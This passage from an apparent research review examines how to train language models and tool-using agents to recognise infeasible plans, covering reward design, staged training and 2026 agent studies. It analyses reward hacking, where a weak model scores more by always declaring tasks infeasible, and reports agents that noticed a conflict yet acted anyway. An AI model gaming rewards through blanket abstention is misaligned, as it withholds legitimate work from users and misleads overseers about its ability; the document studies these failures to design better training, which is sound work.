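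Like BanglaPlan's experiment, this one used supervised training on answers without reasoning, but the model didn't end up giving the same answer every time. It was larger than BanglaPlan's model, it trained on about twelve times as many examples of each problem as BanglaPlan had in total, and the two kinds of task were balanced. No experiment has shown which of these differences mattered.

The fine-tuned model may also rely on shortcuts. A simple count can show that some embeddings are infeasible, for instance when they need more connections than the hardware has. On embeddings that differed from its training data, the model recognised only 75.6% of the infeasible cases. Its verdict could help an agent decide whether to keep searching, but doesn't prove that no plan exists.

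Near-identical twins, such as the concert trip with budgets of $470 and $469, make shortcuts harder to learn because a model can no longer infer from a low budget that a task is infeasible. But twins also make half the training tasks infeasible. If a model can't tell them apart and solves 4% of the feasible ones, always answering "infeasible" earns an average of 0.5 points per task, while planning earns 0.02. For planning to score higher, the penalty for a false abstention would have to exceed 0.96 points.

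Using the paired score described earlier as the reward would remove that incentive, but a weak planner would get very little reward and might not learn. BanglaPlan's annotators favoured narrow conflicts, and the 2B model still called almost everything infeasible, so narrow conflicts alone are not enough. None of these studies compared training on twins with training on unpaired tasks.

### Credit for naming the conflict

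A stricter reward gives the point for "infeasible" only if the model also names a correct minimal conflict set, which a solver can check. Suppose a model always answers "infeasible" and guesses the right set 5% of the time. If a quarter of the tasks are infeasible (q = 0.25), it earns 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 points per task. That is less than the 0.03 it would earn by always attempting a plan and succeeding on 4% of feasible tasks (s = 0.04). Partial credit weakens this protection. If the verdict alone earns half a point, always answering "infeasible" earns about 0.13 points per task and again scores higher than planning.

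The closest experiment is *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the unanswerable mathematics problems described above. The model had to refuse and then either identify the missing information or ask a useful question. The experiment doesn't show that this approach works for planning, because naming one deleted number is easier than finding four requirements that conflict only when combined.

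### Training in stages

A model that never names a correct conflict set can't receive the stricter reward, so it needs to be trained on examples first. *Abstain-R1* starts with supervised training and then uses reinforcement learning. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) does the same. Its first stage teaches the model to judge whether a question has enough information before trying to solve it. Its second stage rewards correct abstention and also checks that the final answer agrees with the judgement, because a model may judge that information is missing and answer anyway.

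Judging a request before trying to solve it may work better for missing information than for infeasible plans. A reader can often see that a price is missing before doing any calculations, but may have to try several schedules to find that three meetings don't fit. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a reward for stopping as soon as the model detects missing information. In planning, a similar reward could teach a model to declare a request infeasible before it has ruled out every plan.

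Based on the reward threshold, a developer could also stage training by keeping the share of infeasible tasks below s / (1 + s) and raising it as the model improves. The share would be under 4% for a model that solves 4% of feasible tasks and under a third for one that solves half. It should stay above zero so that the model can sometimes earn a reward for saying "infeasible". Nobody has tested this schedule on planning tasks.

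### Experiments with agents

Evidence from agents that use tools is much more limited. Zhao and colleagues list recognising infeasibility as one of the hard constraints in PlanningBench's generator, but they don't report infeasible tasks separately in their main training results.

In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service agent on tasks in which tools sometimes failed. In some tasks retrying worked, in others the agent had to switch tools, and in the rest every route was blocked, so the right response was to stop and ask for help. The researchers introduced the harder cases gradually, in five phases. They gave no reward for stopping because they feared the agent would stop too early. The agent's success rate with failing tools rose from 20.1% to 26.4%, but the test scored only solvable tasks, so it doesn't show whether the agent learned when to stop.

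In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using agents and found that reinforcement learning left them poor at recognising unsolvable tasks. The researchers attribute this to rewards focused on reaching a goal, which is the q = 0 case in the derivation.

Some agents may need less retraining than their scores suggest. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) used pairs of feasible and conflicting instructions to test agents that operate apps through a screen. GPT-5 correctly stopped in 4.4% of cases where the instruction contradicted itself and 1.1% of those where it contradicted the screen. When prompted to check feasibility first, it correctly stopped in 50.6% and 48.4% of these cases, and its success on feasible instructions stayed at 76.2%.

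Agents sometimes mentioned a conflict and then clicked anyway. The researchers reduced such errors without retraining by altering a model's internal activations whenever they resembled those for conflicting instructions. Together with the prompt, this raised Qwen3-VL-32B's rates of correct stopping from 9.4% to 84.2% and from 7.4% to 71.4%, while its success on feasible instructions fell by one point. But these conflicts were simple, such as an instruction to click "delete" to save a file, and an agent could detect them without checking whether several requirements fit together.
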